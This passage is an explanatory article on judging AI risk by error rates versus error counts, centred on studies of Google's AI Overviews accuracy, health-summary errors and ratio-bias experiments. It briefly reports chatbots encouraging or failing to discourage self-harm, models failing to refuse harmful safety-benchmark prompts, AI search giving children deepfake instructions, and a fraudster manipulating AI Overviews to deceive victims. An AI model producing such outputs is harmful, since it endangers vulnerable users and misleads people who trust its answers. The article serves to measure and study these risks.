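# Error rates and error counts in judging the risk of widely used AI systems

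## What an error rate and an error count each measure

An AI system's error rate is the number of errors it makes divided by the number of times people use it. Its error count is the total number of errors it makes in a stated period. The two figures describe the same mistakes, but seen separately they can give very different impressions of the product. Google's AI-written search summaries, for example, can be 91% accurate and still produce millions of wrong answers an hour. The choice of figure affects what companies promise and what courts and regulators demand of them.

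Take an invented assistant that answers 1 billion questions a day. Its maker might advertise that it is right 99.9% of the time, an error rate of 1 in 1,000 questions. A critic might point out that it gives 1 million wrong answers a day. The critic has only multiplied:

error count = exposure × error rate

1,000,000 wrong answers a day = 1,000,000,000 questions a day × 0.001

Exposure is the number of uses in which an error could have occurred, here the number of questions. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) gives the same relation as E[failures] = Q × p, where Q is the number of queries, p is the chance that a given query fails, and E marks a long-run average. Broadwater assumes that queries fail independently. Without that assumption, the average is the same, but the day-to-day spread can differ. For example, a software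 fault that affects every user on the same afternoon can cause months' worth of errors in a few hours and barely change the yearly rate.

An error rate doesn't measure how many people the errors reach. Suppose that 100 million people each ask an assistant 10 questions a day, that 1 answer in 1,000 is wrong, and that 1 wrong answer in 10,000 harms the person who reads it. The assistant then harms about 100 people a day, or 36,500 a year. That yearly figure is the population risk, meaning the expected number of people harmed in a stated period, and a health ministry that has to treat the injuries needs to know it. A user deciding whether to open the app is more concerned with the individual risk, which is the chance that a given person is harmed in the same period. Here it is about 1 in 2,700 a year if nobody is harmed twice.

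The count has a different weakness. It can rise because people use the system more, even while the system improves. If the maker halves the error rate and use triples, wrong answers go from 1 million a day to 1.5 million. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) estimated a real case of this, using conversations in which US users sought support from chatbots over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Conversations in which the chatbot encouraged such thoughts, or failed to discourage them, rose from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But all conversations of this type rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went badly fell from 60% to about 33%. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every other chatbot. The researchers' uncertainty calculation gave a weight of only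 59% to the interpretation that use was growing while harm per conversation fell.

An error count also cannot rank two systems of different sizes. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked 111 million references in scientific papers for works that do not exist, and subtracted the level of untraceable references found before chatbots came into use. It estimated that in August 2025, PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles, took in 8,140 invented references, and SSRN, a repository of working papers mainly in the social sciences, took in 767. PubMed Central's count was more than ten times higher, but invented references made up 0.27% of its references, compared with 1.91% of SSRN's.

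### The unit of exposure

A rate means little unless readers know what it is a rate of. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy an AI system, requires every rate or loss to be stated with its exposure unit and denominator. The invented assistant errs in 0.1% of questions. If errors occur at random, a user who asks 70 questions a week has an almost 7% chance of getting at least one wrong answer that week. Both figures are correct, and a company could publish either one.

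Vehicles raise the same problem. Two robotaxi fleets could each crash once per million miles. If the average trip is 3 miles in one fleet and 12 in the other, the second crashes four times as often per trip, though it drives no worse.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, measured the rate per conversation. They analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude and found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in fewer than 1 in 1,000. They added that even such low rates produce meaningful absolute numbers, given the scale of AI use. The rate per user would be different, since a frequent user has hundreds of conversations a year and a few people may account for many of the worrying ones.

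The measure of exposure also has to fit the kind of error. An assistant can fail to refuse a dangerous request only when somebody makes one. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, therefore multiplied the share of test prompts that a model failed to refuse by how often such requests appear in real chat logs. In their example, Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, refused 97.8% of the self-harm prompts and 95.1% of the hateful or toxic ones. Hateful or toxic requests were nearly three times as common in the logs. The expected frequency of failures was therefore roughly 1 per 100,000 queries for self-harm and 7 per 100,000 for hateful or toxic requests, a larger relative difference than between the failure rates alone.

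### A count without a known exposure

An error count can't be converted into a rate without the total number of uses. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material in legal filings, typically citations of cases that never existed. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database contained 2,334 cases on November 23, 2026. With some exceptions, it includes a case only if a court or tribunal has found or implied that a party relied on invented material. Charlotin says in *AI Hallucination Cases* that the database does not track the "necessarily wider" universe of fake citations or of AI use in filings. Calculating a rate would require the number of filings that people draft with AI.

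The trend is also unclear. A running total like this can be expected to grow whether or not the underlying problem gets worse. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), a paper on how AI models handle missing legal authority, cites a public tracker with 2,203 matters, 1,264 of them from 2026, and concludes that the number of cases keeps growing. *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) separately counted more than 1,000 filings with fabricated citations and also found growth from year to year. But Charlotin's quarterly figures for 2026 fell from 462 to 435 to 376, with 117 so far in the fourth quarter when Robert wrote. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools.

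Meanwhile, AI use has grown. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at law firms used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. If the number of AI-drafted filings also grew, the error rate fell faster than the count. But the count also depends on how often judges and opposing lawyers notice a fake citation, and on how soon Charlotin finds the decision. Mengesha and colleagues likewise criticize raw incident counts in general for mixing the willingness to report, the amount of use and the harm per use. Robert quotes Charlotin as saying, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered."

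Even a careful reader can draw the wrong comparison from such a list. In February 2026 a US federal appeals court quoted the database's figure of 239 cases involving American lawyers. Two weeks later, eDiscovery Today's *Hallucinations by US Lawyers Aren’t as Bad as You Think* (2026) re-sorted the data. Of 982 cases worldwide, US lawyers were solely responsible for 257, and Americans representing themselves for 412. These figures correct the idea that the list is mostly about lawyers, but they don't show which group errs more often, because the number of AI-assisted filings from each group is missing. Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, gives the same warning about a British collection of 100 confirmed or suspected incidents, where people without lawyers account for 64% and lawyers for 18%.

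### From errors to expected harm

Even when exposure is known, a plain error count gives a misspelled street name the same weight as a wrong drug dose. The first fix is to replace the single error rate with a severity distribution, which shows what share of the errors are trivial, harmful or catastrophic. Testers seldom do this. Of the 210 AI safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed, 79% relied mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail rates, and only 36 distinguished levels of severity.

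What a tester counts as an error can greatly change how two models compare. Broadwater ran about 90 risky prompts 100 times each through two small models, Google's Gemma 3N and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. When only harmful replies counted as failures, Gemma failed 4.25 times as often as GPT-OSS. Including replies that merely failed to refuse raised the ratio to 11.37. Also including gibberish, which GPT-OSS produced in about 6% of runs, lowered it to 2.49.

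The next factor is the share of errors that people act on, meaning that someone believes the error and lets it change a decision. In *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, Srivastava and Sah (2026) split expected loss into the chance of a failure, the chance that the failure leads to harm, and the size of the harm. They prove that the middle term equals the chance that a faulty output is executed, provided that harm requires execution and that execution always causes harm. For a chatbot that gives advice, execution means that the user follows it. Many people follow bad advice without harm, so the second condition is too strong for chatbots, and harm per acted-on error has to be a separate factor that can be zero. The share acted on is also hard to observe. Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for harm because a chat transcript often does not show what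 the user did afterwards.

The last term is what would have happened anyway. The counterfactual source is whatever the user would have consulted had the AI system not answered: a search engine, a relative, perhaps nobody. Its errors do harm too, and the calculation subtracts that harm. Srivastava calls the difference incremental loss and notes that it can be negative. Put together:

expected harm = exposure × [error rate × share acted on × harm per acted-on error, added up over the severity levels] − harm the counterfactual source would have done in the same uses

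Banks have long calculated expected credit loss with the same kind of product, multiplying the chance that a borrower defaults by the share of the loan the bank would lose and by the amount outstanding. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) builds a formula for harm from AI agents by analogy with this calculation.

Suppose two AI assistants each answer 10 million tax questions in one filing season. A user who acts on a trivial error, such as the wrong name for a form, loses $1 worth of time. A user who acts on a serious error, such as a wrong deadline, pays $1,000 in penalties. Users act on half of each assistant's trivial errors. Assistant A shows the official page beside each deadline, so users act on 10% of its serious errors, compared with 20% of assistant B's. Without an assistant, the same people would have asked relatives or searched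 forums, and lost $1 million in total.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 |
| Trivial errors | 200,000 (2%) | 40,000 (0.4%) |
| Serious errors | 1,000 (0.01%) | 10,000 (0.1%) |
| All errors | 201,000 | 50,000 |
| Trivial errors acted on | 100,000 | 20,000 |
| Serious errors acted on | 100 | 2,000 |
| Harm from errors | $200,000 | $2,020,000 |
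| Harm from counterfactual source | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Expected harm | −$800,000 | +$1,020,000 |

Assistant A makes four times as many errors as Assistant B but leaves its users $800,000 better off, while B costs its users about $1 million. If twice as many similar people used A, its error count and the savings would both double. However, this result depends on how many of A's serious errors users act on. If they acted on all of them, the harm from errors would rise to $1.1 million, and A would be slightly worse than the relatives and the forums.

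The harms in this example are easy to add up because they are all financial, but many harms are not. Srivastava refuses to put a price on non-monetary harms in order to add them to financial ones. The formula also gives an average, which can be small even when a disaster is possible, so Srivastava asks for a separate look at severe but plausible scenarios. Finally, the formula covers only errors, so it leaves out the damage a system can do when it works as intended or when someone misuses it.

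### Four positions on which figure should decide

Most disputes about widely used AI systems involve a residual error rate, the rate that remains after all reasonable safeguards. People disagree about which figure to use in deciding whether this rate is acceptable, and four positions are common.

Some people judge a system by its error rate, because users can see from it how likely the next answer is to be wrong, and regulators can use it to compare a small product with a large one or this year's version with last year's. By this measure assistant B is better, with an error rate of 0.5% against about 2%. The usual complaint is that a system with a given error rate passes whether a thousand people use it or a billion.

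Others judge by the count, because society has to deal with every error. *Commit or Abstain?* points out that each filing with bad citations adds work to already overburdened courts, and millions of sound filings do not reduce that work. Mengesha and colleagues likewise warn that absolute harm can be large and growing even as harm per use falls. Assistant B also does better by this measure, since both assistants answered the same number of questions. One objection to judging by the count is that a cap on total errors would penalize a product for being popular, even if its users would otherwise turn to something worse.

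A third group counts only severe errors that people act on. This reverses the verdict, because A has 100 such errors and B has 2,000. *AI Mismatches* (2025), a paper on spotting harm before anyone builds a system, gives the example of an unwanted song on Spotify, which the listener skips. It also allows that severe errors might be acceptable if they are rare. It is hard to decide which errors are too minor to count, because A's trivial errors cost its users $100,000 altogether, as much as its serious ones.

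The fourth position is to compare the system with the alternative. The comparison is often with the human baseline, the error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions, though many users would otherwise have used a search engine or gone without. Mengesha and colleagues say that a full analysis must consider net harm, which subtracts the harm avoided. By that test, A is worth having and B is not. But the people an AI system harms may not be the people it spares, and whoever chose the system may have to answer for the harm. *When is using AI the rational choice?* (2025) works through an invented health case in which using AI raises the value of the outcomes from 0.18 to 0.40. After a deduction for serious misses that could later be traced to the choice of AI, its value to the person choosing drops to 0.15, less than the value of going without AI.

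## Google's AI Overviews: 91% accurate and millions of wrong answers an hour

AI Overviews are the AI-written summaries that Google has shown above its search results since 2024. By mid-2026 they had more than 2.5 billion monthly users (Gülen, 2026, *Google says AI Overviews reach 2.5 billion monthly users*). In April 2026 The New York Times published both an error rate and an error count for them in one article, and other newsrooms reported one or the other. Austria's Der Standard reported that the summaries are wrong one time in ten. Ars Technica wrote in its headline that they tell "millions of lies per hour". Times Now reported thousands of incorrect answers a day, which is far too low by any of the estimates below. Oumi, the AI startup that did the testing for the Times, lists all three headlines on its blog.

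### How Oumi arrived at 91%

Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI built to test AI models. It ran the questions through Google Search in October 2025, when the Gemini 2 model answered the most complex ones, and again in February 2026, after Google had upgraded to Gemini 3. The Star's *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?*, a reprint of the Times article, reports that Oumi analyzed 4,326 searches each time and that 85% of the summaries were correct in October and 91% in February. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that linked to pages that did not fully support them rose from 37% to 56%.

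*Oumi’s Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy* (Webb, 2026) gives Oumi's own account of the procedure. Software typed each question into Google, took a screenshot of the summary and downloaded the passages it cited. If no summary appeared, the software waited a minute and tried again, several times if necessary. OpenAI's GPT-5 then compared the summary with SimpleQA's answer, and an Oumi model named HallOumi++ checked each claim against the cited passages. Oumi kept only the summaries whose citations all pointed to specific passages that the software could find. For Gemini 3, that left 1,609 summaries, covering 37% of the questions. The published figures don't show whether the excluded summaries were better or worse than those Oumi kept.

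Of the 1,609 summaries, 91% had the right answer, but only 39% had both the right answer and full support for every other claim. The 37% and 56% in the Times match a smaller comparison of 158 questions that Oumi could assess in both rounds. Webb gives these figures as shares of all answers; as shares of the correct answers, they would be about 42% and 60%. The larger sample gives 57% for February, close to the Times's 56%, but the evidence for a decline in support comes from only the 158 questions. Among those, wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, a difference of about eight questions.

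Google told the Times that the study had "serious holes", because SimpleQA contains wrong answers and does not reflect what people search for. *Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem* (Ortiz, 2026) reports that Google also objected to the use of one AI to grade another. For correctness, this objection is weaker than it sounds, because GPT-5 had an answer key, and matching a summary to a known answer is easier than checking a fact from scratch. People at Oumi also checked small samples by hand. On 25 accurate summaries, they found no false positives from HallOumi and about 3% false negatives.

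Still, a small grading fault matters a great deal when counting errors. Suppose GPT-5 wrongly failed 2 of every 100 correct summaries. The true accuracy would be about 93% instead of 91%, a small change, but the error rate would be about 7% instead of 9%, and any count based on it would shrink by a fifth. Mistakes in SimpleQA's answer key have the same effect. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions, and Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on the two versions are within about 3% of each other. A difference of three percentage points is small compared with 91% accuracy, but it is a third of a 9% error rate.

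Google's complaint about the choice of questions is more serious. According to Ortiz, OpenAI's trainers browsed the web to write questions with a single indisputable answer that would not change over time. Each question also had to make GPT-4o or GPT-3.5, two older OpenAI models, invent an answer. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out that this selection raises the failure rate. In Google's tests, Gemini 3 on its own gave incorrect information 28% of the time. Google says Overviews are more accurate because they draw on search results first.

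But the same selection leaves out questions that may be harder for an AI system. The Times article opens with a Toronto data analyst who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died. The summary stated that there were no credible reports of his death, directly above a newspaper story about it. SimpleQA would not contain a question like this, whose answer had just changed because of a recent event. Also, GPT-5 graded only the answer to the question asked, so a summary that gave the right year but made a false claim about something else counted as correct.

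Maarten Sap, a language researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that Google's point about the questions was "somewhat valid" but that outside tests are crucial. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, noted that Google has not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy figures. The 9% is therefore the best public error rate for the summaries, but it comes from hard trivia questions asked in February 2026, and Google has launched newer models since.

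### Rebuilding the hourly count

Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year. The headline count follows from that figure and a rounded error rate:

5,000,000,000,000 searches ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 571,000,000 searches an hour

571,000,000 searches × 0.10 ≈ 57,000,000 wrong answers an hour

TechSpot reported this result as more than 57 million wrong answers an hour, or nearly 1 million a minute, while the Times wrote "tens of millions". The measured error rate of 9% would give 51 million. Either way, the calculation assumes that Google shows a summary for every search, but many searches produce none.

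In *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, Chandler (2026) assumed that half of all searches trigger a summary. At a 9% error rate, this gives 225 billion wrong summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. Later estimates from two web-analytics companies are close to that assumption. *Almost Half Of Google Searches Have AI Overviews & Climbing* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Similarweb put the share at about 43% of queries, up from about 15% earlier, and Semrush put it at about 48%.

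*Measuring Google AI Overviews*, by Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) of Washington University in St. Louis, reports a much lower figure. The researchers submitted 55,393 trending queries to Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and got a summary for 13.7% of them. With that share, the count of wrong answers drops to about 7 million an hour. The last column of the table uses an invented error rate of 3% for summaries of ordinary searches, a third of the rate in Oumi's test.

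| Share of searches with a summary | Summaries an hour | Wrong an hour at 9% | Wrong an hour at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (headline count) | 571 million | 51 million | 17 million |
| 50% (Chandler's assumption) | 285 million | 26 million | 8.6 million |
| 43% (Similarweb) | 245 million | 22 million | 7.4 million |
| 13.7% (Xu and colleagues) | 78 million | 7.0 million | 2.3 million |

Xu and colleagues measured the 13.7% carefully, but on an unusual set of searches. They took their queries from Google Trends, which lists popular or rising phrases, and 51% of the queries were about sport. Most were short. Only 3.4% of two-word queries triggered a summary, compared with 58.1% of queries with six or more words and 64.7% of those that began with a question word. Browsing data from the Pew Research Center, reported by Fortune (2025), show a similar pattern, with summaries for 8% of searches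 of one or two words and 53% of those with ten or more. A set with more questions and fewer searches about sport would trigger summaries much more often. The study's software also always searched from Virginia with a fresh browser, and the study gave phrases typed by millions of people about the same weight as phrases typed by thousands.

The share of searches with a summary and the error rate also depend on each other. Google's policy is to show summaries where it has high confidence in their quality, so the searches without one may be those the system would have handled worst. Oumi's software kept retrying each question until a summary appeared or it gave up. The 13.7% share comes mostly from sports and entertainment phrases and the 9% error rate comes from trivia questions, so multiplying them doesn't describe any actual group of searches. A proper count, which probably only Google could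 do, would multiply the number of searches of each kind by the share with a summary and by the error rate of those summaries, then add up the results.

The "millions an hour" claim holds in every row of the table. Bader told Ortiz that people should worry more about the scale than about the accuracy rate. The count per user is much smaller. If the wrong summaries were spread evenly across Google's 2.5 billion monthly users, Chandler's 225 billion a year would mean 90 for each user, or about one every four days. The 13.7% share would mean about 25 a year, or roughly one every two weeks.

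### Claims that the cited pages don't support

Xu and colleagues checked whether each claim in the summaries agreed with the pages Google cited for it, not whether the claim was true. They could do this without an answer key. An AI model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the summaries into 98,020 claims and compared each with the full text of the cited pages. It found that 89.0% of the claims were supported, either explicitly or in broader terms, and 11.0% were not.

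The most common fault, affecting 7.0% of the claims, was that none of the cited pages mentioned the matter. For example, one summary listed AXS as a site selling tickets for the Coachella music festival, but none of its sources named AXS. A cited page contradicted another 2.7% of the claims. In one such case, the summary had the Artemis II mission orbiting the Moon, while its source described only a flyby. For the last 1.4%, the sources disagreed with each other.

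The grading seems sound. Two people relabeled 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 from each category, and agreed with 98. In the other two, the model had erred in Google's favor. The larger uncertainty concerns pages that the researchers could not or did not read. They left out social media and video sites, so a claim that came from a YouTube video would count as unsupported. If every doubtful claim in a summary that cited such a site were supported there, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather queries also distorted the results, because forecast pages had changed by the time the software downloaded them, which made correct temperatures look like errors.

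Oumi found that about 33% of claims were unsupported, far more than Xu and colleagues found. The difference probably comes partly from the questions and partly from the standard of support. Oumi compared the claims only with the specific passages that Google had linked to, while Xu and colleagues searched the whole page. Oumi's method reflects what a reader would see by following a link and reading only the highlighted sentence.

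The rate also depends on the unit counted. Only 11.0% of claims lacked support, but 58% of summaries had at least one unsupported claim, because a typical summary contains about a dozen claims. If 13.7% of searches produce a summary, the same data would give more than 100 million unsupported claims an hour, about 16 times the number of wrong answers in the table. Treating that figure as a count of errors would confuse lack of support with falsehood. An unsupported claim may be true, and a claim that accurately repeats its source may be false because the source is wrong.

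Google's summaries cited fairly credible sources. Xu and colleagues used a credibility score that combines expert and public ratings of websites and runs from 0 to 1, with Reuters at 1.0 and Facebook at about 0.41. The sites cited in summaries averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all first-page results for the same queries. About 14% of the citations went to platforms such as YouTube, Facebook and Reddit, compared with half of the first-page links. The gap in scores shrinks near the top of the page and reverses for the first search result, which scored 0.78 against 0.74 for the summary's sources in comparisons within each query. The scores cover only 60% of the cited pages and 49% of the ordinary results.

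The researchers found that a summary's faithfulness to its sources had little to do with the quality of those sources, which suggests that Google cannot fix unsupported claims just by citing better websites.

### A museum's opening year and a liver test

Most of the mistakes in the Times article are harmless. One summary gave 1987 as the year Bob Marley's home became a museum, but the museum opened on May 11, 1986. In another case, Google found the website of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, which lists the cellist Yo-Yo Ma as a member, but reported that there was no record of his induction.

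In January 2026 The Guardian reported a different kind of mistake. When its journalists typed "what is the normal range for liver blood tests" into Google, the summary gave a mass of numbers with little context. It made no allowance for a patient's age, sex, ethnicity or nationality, according to the version of the report carried by the Irish Examiner, *Google removes some AI summaries after users’ health put at risk*. Vanessa Hebditch of the charity the British Liver Trust added that people with serious liver disease can have normal results on these tests, and that the summary did not warn them of this. Someone reassured by the numbers might skip a follow-up appointment.

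Google removed the summaries for that query and for "what is the normal range for liver function tests". The Guardian found that "lft reference range" and "lft test reference range" still produced them. Several hours later, a reporter who tried the variants got no summaries, but Google still offered to answer in AI Mode, its chatbot-style search, according to *Google removes AI Overviews for certain medical queries*. Other summaries that The Guardian had flagged, about cancer and mental health, stayed up, although experts had called them "completely wrong" and "really dangerous". Google said it kept them because they linked to well-known, reputable sources and told people when to seek expert advice. The Guardian later reported that the health disclaimers do not appear when users first see the advice, and Google did not deny it, according to the Irish Examiner's *Google puts users at risk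 by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews*.

Google reduced exposure to wrong answers on the liver queries by no longer answering certain wordings. Users can easily get the same answer by rewording the query, as The Guardian did with its variants. Outsiders can't tell how many wrong answers the removal prevented, because they don't know how many people typed the blocked wordings.

The liver summary might have passed an ordinary accuracy test. According to The Independent's *Google removes multiple AI health summaries*, Google told reporters that its own clinicians had reviewed the examples and found that in many instances the information "was not inaccurate" and was supported by high-quality websites. This may well be true of the individual numbers, but Hebditch's complaint was about what the summary left out. Xu and colleagues checked claims against sources and found 94.8% of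 health claims supported, the highest share of any topic they tested, though from only 74 summaries. A table of liver values copied correctly from a hospital website would have raised that score. SimpleQA could not have detected the problem either, because it includes only questions with one indisputable answer, and the right range depends on the patient and the laboratory.

Suppose testers weighted each error by its severity, counting a trivial error as 1 and an error that makes a patient miss treatment as 1,000. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 summaries, the old version of the system makes 1,500 errors, one of them severe, and the new version makes 900, two of them severe.

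| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 85% | 91% |
| Trivial errors | 1,499 | 898 |
| Severe errors | 1 | 2 |
| Weighted errors | 2,499 | 2,898 |

Accuracy improves by exactly as much as Oumi measured, but the weighted total gets 16% worse. With a weight of 500 instead of 1,000, the new version would be better on both measures, so the choice of weight can determine which version has the better total.

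A real figure of this kind would also need data that nobody outside Google has. The testers would have to sample actual searches in proportion to how often people make them, and include enough health, legal and financial questions for rare severe errors to show up. Sap told Ortiz that dangerous health answers are hard to study without knowing what people type into Google. Specialists would then have to read the summaries, because only someone who knows that a warning belongs there would notice it was missing. Finally, the testers would have to find out which errors readers acted on and what happened to those readers. Menczer (2026) argues in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that this last step is currently impossible, because no record of harm from AI guidance exists outside the platform and users have no channel for reporting it.

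Surveys can't establish how many people AI health information has harmed. In November, Liver UK (2026), as Hebditch's charity is now called, joined other British health charities in asking the government for safety standards and for monitoring of harm from AI health information. It cited a finding that more than a third of people aged 18 to 24 know someone who suffered serious harm after a health decision based on false or misleading information. But the question covered all kinds of information, not just AI answers, and several respondents may have had the same person in mind.

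Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that reviews technology for families, looked for severe failures directly. *Google Search AI is under fire after safety report slams its safeguards* (Bonggolto, 2026) reports that the nonprofit's testers ran more than 2,600 searches from children's accounts and rated Google's AI search features an "Unacceptable Risk". The failures included instructions for making deepfakes and poor responses to mental health crises. *Google fires back at report claiming Search's AI tools are unsafe* (McNeal, 2026) reports Google's reply that the queries were "ambiguous and contrived" and did not reflect how people use Search. Google had made much the same objection to Oumi. The objection bears on how often children see such answers, but the deepfake instructions are just as harmful to a child who finds them.

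The severity of an error is also hard to judge from the text of an answer alone. The FBI alleges that an Oregon man used manipulated AI Overviews to convince women that he was an NFL player, and that he and a partner took $1.3 million from dozens of victims (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Man Used Poisoned Google AI Overviews to Trick Women*). On the page, a false statement that a man played professional football looks about as serious as a wrong date for a museum. Courts may rule on false answers before a severity scale exists. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) describes a ruling against the company in June.

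### What searchers would have read instead

Ordinary websites can be wrong too, and none of these figures subtracts the errors people would have read there without AI Overviews. The Decoder pointed out this gap in its article on the Oumi analysis.

In three of the printed examples, a user with only the links had a good chance of finding the truth. Hulk Hogan's death was in the headline just below the summary, and the Hall of Fame's website listed Yo-Yo Ma. Google named the wrong river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, although it had found a tourism website with the right one. In the museum example, however, the summary's sources were a Facebook post without an opening date, a travel blog with an inexact one and a Wikipedia page that gave both 1986 and 1987. Someone who read all three might still have come away with the wrong year.

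Pew found that users who saw an AI summary clicked on a search result in 8% of visits, compared with 15% for those who saw none, according to Chandler. The two groups may have been searching for different things. *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) avoided this problem with a field experiment that randomly decided whether a user's results included the summaries. The experiment involved 1,065 people who used Chrome on a desktop computer, PPC Land reports. The summaries reduced clicks to other websites by 39.8% and increased searches without any click by 34.5%, Agarwal and Sen wrote in ProMarket.

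So without an AI Overview, some searches would have led the user to open a website. In many others, the user would have read only the titles and short extracts on the results page, or nothing. Pew's figures suggest that this second group is large, since most visits ended with no click on a result even when there was no summary. A person who learns nothing about the normal range for a liver test is at least not falsely reassured by Google, though they may know no more about whether they need a follow-up.

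The experiment in *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* comes closest to directly comparing summaries with ordinary results. Agarwal and Sen found that the summaries made search no more satisfying, but they did not test what users had learned. Satisfaction is a poor substitute for accuracy because users may be satisfied with a wrong answer, such as the claim that the Marley museum opened in 1987.

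The credibility scores of Xu and colleagues offer indirect evidence about which method leaves people better informed. The summary's sources were more credible than what users would have found by reading the first page of results at random, but slightly less credible than the first link, so the comparison depends on what users would otherwise have read. Even a clear advantage in sources would not settle the question, because a summary can misreport a good source, as it did with the Hall of Fame.

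Human reference works would be another natural comparison. Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that AI Overviews reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%, so for some readers the summary replaced the encyclopedia. But neither they nor Oumi tested people using Wikipedia or a printed encyclopedia on the same questions. SimpleQA would favor the humans in such a test. Its answer key comes from people who browsed the web for the answers, so patient human searchers should do very well, and its questions were included only if an AI model had answered them incorrectly.

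A fair test could borrow Agarwal and Sen's design. Researchers would hide the summaries from a random half of users, let everyone search for things they wanted to know, and then grade the answers they reported. The difference in error rates between the two groups would show the summaries' net effect. At 78 million summaries an hour and a 9% error rate, Google shows about 7 million wrong answers an hour. Assuming users believe what they read, the summaries would prevent about 2.3 million errors an hour if the same users would otherwise have been wrong 12% of the time, but would add about 3.1 million if they would otherwise have been wrong 5% of the time.

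## Experiments on how people judge percentages and counts

Journalists described the same test of Google's AI summaries as finding one wrong answer in ten or millions of lies an hour. Psychologists have studied how people react to such equivalent figures since the 1980s, mostly with examples involving deaths, lotteries and psychiatric patients. In some experiments, people respond to a count and pay too little attention to the total behind it, while in others they respond to a proportion and hardly notice how large the total is.

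### Ratio bias

*How to make a risk seem riskier* (Bonner and Newell, 2008) describes a 1997 experiment in which Yamagishi showed people death rates for well-known causes of death, some per 100 people and others per 10,000, and asked them to rate the risks. They rated cancer as riskier when told it killed 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told it killed 24.14 out of 100, although the second risk is almost twice as high.

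Psychologists call this tendency to judge an unlikely event as likelier when the ratio consists of large numbers ratio bias. The usual explanation is denominator neglect, in which people compare 1,286 deaths with 24 and adjust too little for the size of the two groups. Pinto-Prades and colleagues found a similar effect in 2006 when they asked people to choose between medical treatments. Participants who saw the risk as deaths per 100 patients would accept up to a 37.1% chance of death, while those who saw it as deaths per 1,000 would accept only 17.6%.

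The denominator can also be a period of time. Bonner and Newell asked 48 students at the University of New South Wales to rate 11 causes of death in Australia on a scale from 0 (no risk at all) to 25. Each student rated them once with deaths per day and once with deaths per year, about a week apart. For cancer, the figures were 100 deaths a day and 36,500 a year. The average rating was 13.23 with the daily figures and 14.53 with the yearly ones, and every cause had a higher average rating with the yearly figure. The difference of 1.3 points is modest, though larger than the gap between cancer and heart disease in the daily version. However, 18 of the 48 students gave higher ratings on average with the daily figures.

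Anyone who publishes an error count has to choose a time period. If Google shows 7 million wrong answers an hour, it shows about 61 billion a year, and Bonner and Newell's result suggests that the yearly figure would alarm people more. But the largest number they tested was 36,500, so the effect may differ for numbers in the billions.

In the best-known experiment on ratio bias, reported in *Conflict Between Intuitive and Rational Processing*, Denes-Raj and Epstein (1994) offered participants $1 each time they drew a red jelly bean. A small bowl held 1 red bean in 10. A large bowl held more red beans but gave worse odds, such as 7 in 100. According to *Innumeracy and incentives* (Dale, Rudski and colleagues, 2007), 61% chose the large bowl when it held 9 red beans in 100, and 40% when it held 7. A majority therefore chose the worse bowl only when the difference in odds was very small.

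Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2004), in *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, report that these participants knew the probabilities were against them but felt they had a better chance with more red beans. Printing the percentage next to the count may therefore not be enough to keep the count from swaying people's judgment.

Passerini, Macchi and Bagassi (2012), in *A methodological approach to ratio bias*, compare two explanations. According to the theory Epstein favors, people have a fast, intuitive way of thinking that handles single numbers more easily than ratios, and small numbers more easily than large ones. Fuzzy-trace theory holds that people get confused because the red beans are also part of the total, so they compare the red beans alone. For likely events, fuzzy-trace theory predicts that 90 chances in 100 will look better than 9 in 10, while Epstein's theory predicts no such preference.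 If fuzzy-trace theory is right, a company might be able to impress people with a huge count of correct answers, just as a critic can alarm them with a huge count of wrong ones.

### Mental images of victims

Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence risk assessment and risk communication*, found a large difference between formats such as "20%" and "20 out of 100" among forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, who assess patients for the courts. Denominator neglect can't explain why "20 out of 100" would sound worse, since both formats contain the number 20.

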